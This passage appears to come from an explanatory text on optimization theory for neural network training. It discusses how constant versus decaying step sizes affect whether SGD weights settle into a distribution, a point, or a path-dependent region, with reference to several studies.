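A distribution seems the right kind of limit for the ImageNet runs at a constant learning rate, because the weights were still moving after the loss had levelled off. This kind of limit is much less useful for training a large language model, because developers normally stop while the loss is still falling. For such a run, a model of the path of the weights is more informative than either kind of limit, but central flows have so far been practical only for small networks.

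### Step sizes that fall to zero

Shrinking the step size can turn a limiting distribution into a point, as under Robbins and Monro's conditions. Averaging the iterates has the same effect in noisy least squares. However, according to *Stochastic Differential Equations models for Least-Squares Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024), both methods take longer to reach the exact solution than a constant step size takes to reach its stationary distribution.

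For neural networks, Zhang and colleagues prove that if the loss levels off while the gradient is nonzero, a sufficiently small step size lowers the expected loss at the next step. This fits the drop in loss that usually follows a cut in the learning rate. The theorem covers only that step, and later steps may lead into sharper regions, as they did when the 2021 experiments moved the edge from 200 to 300.

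If the step size falls so fast that it violates the first of Robbins and Monro's conditions, the weights may stop far from any minimum. Chandramoorthy and colleagues study constant learning rates partly to avoid such arbitrary end points. One of Zhang and colleagues' Transformer-XL runs used a cosine schedule, and its gradient norm did not go to zero either. The fact that weights stop moving at the end of a schedule is therefore weak evidence that the run has found a stationary point.

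A slower decay in the step size leaves time to reach a minimum but also makes the result depend more on the path. In Azizian and colleagues' analogy, lowering the step size cools the system, and moves between groups of stationary points become exponentially rarer. The starting point would eventually stop affecting the iterates if the step size were constant, but when it falls, they may stay permanently in the region they had reached when the steps became too small to leave it.
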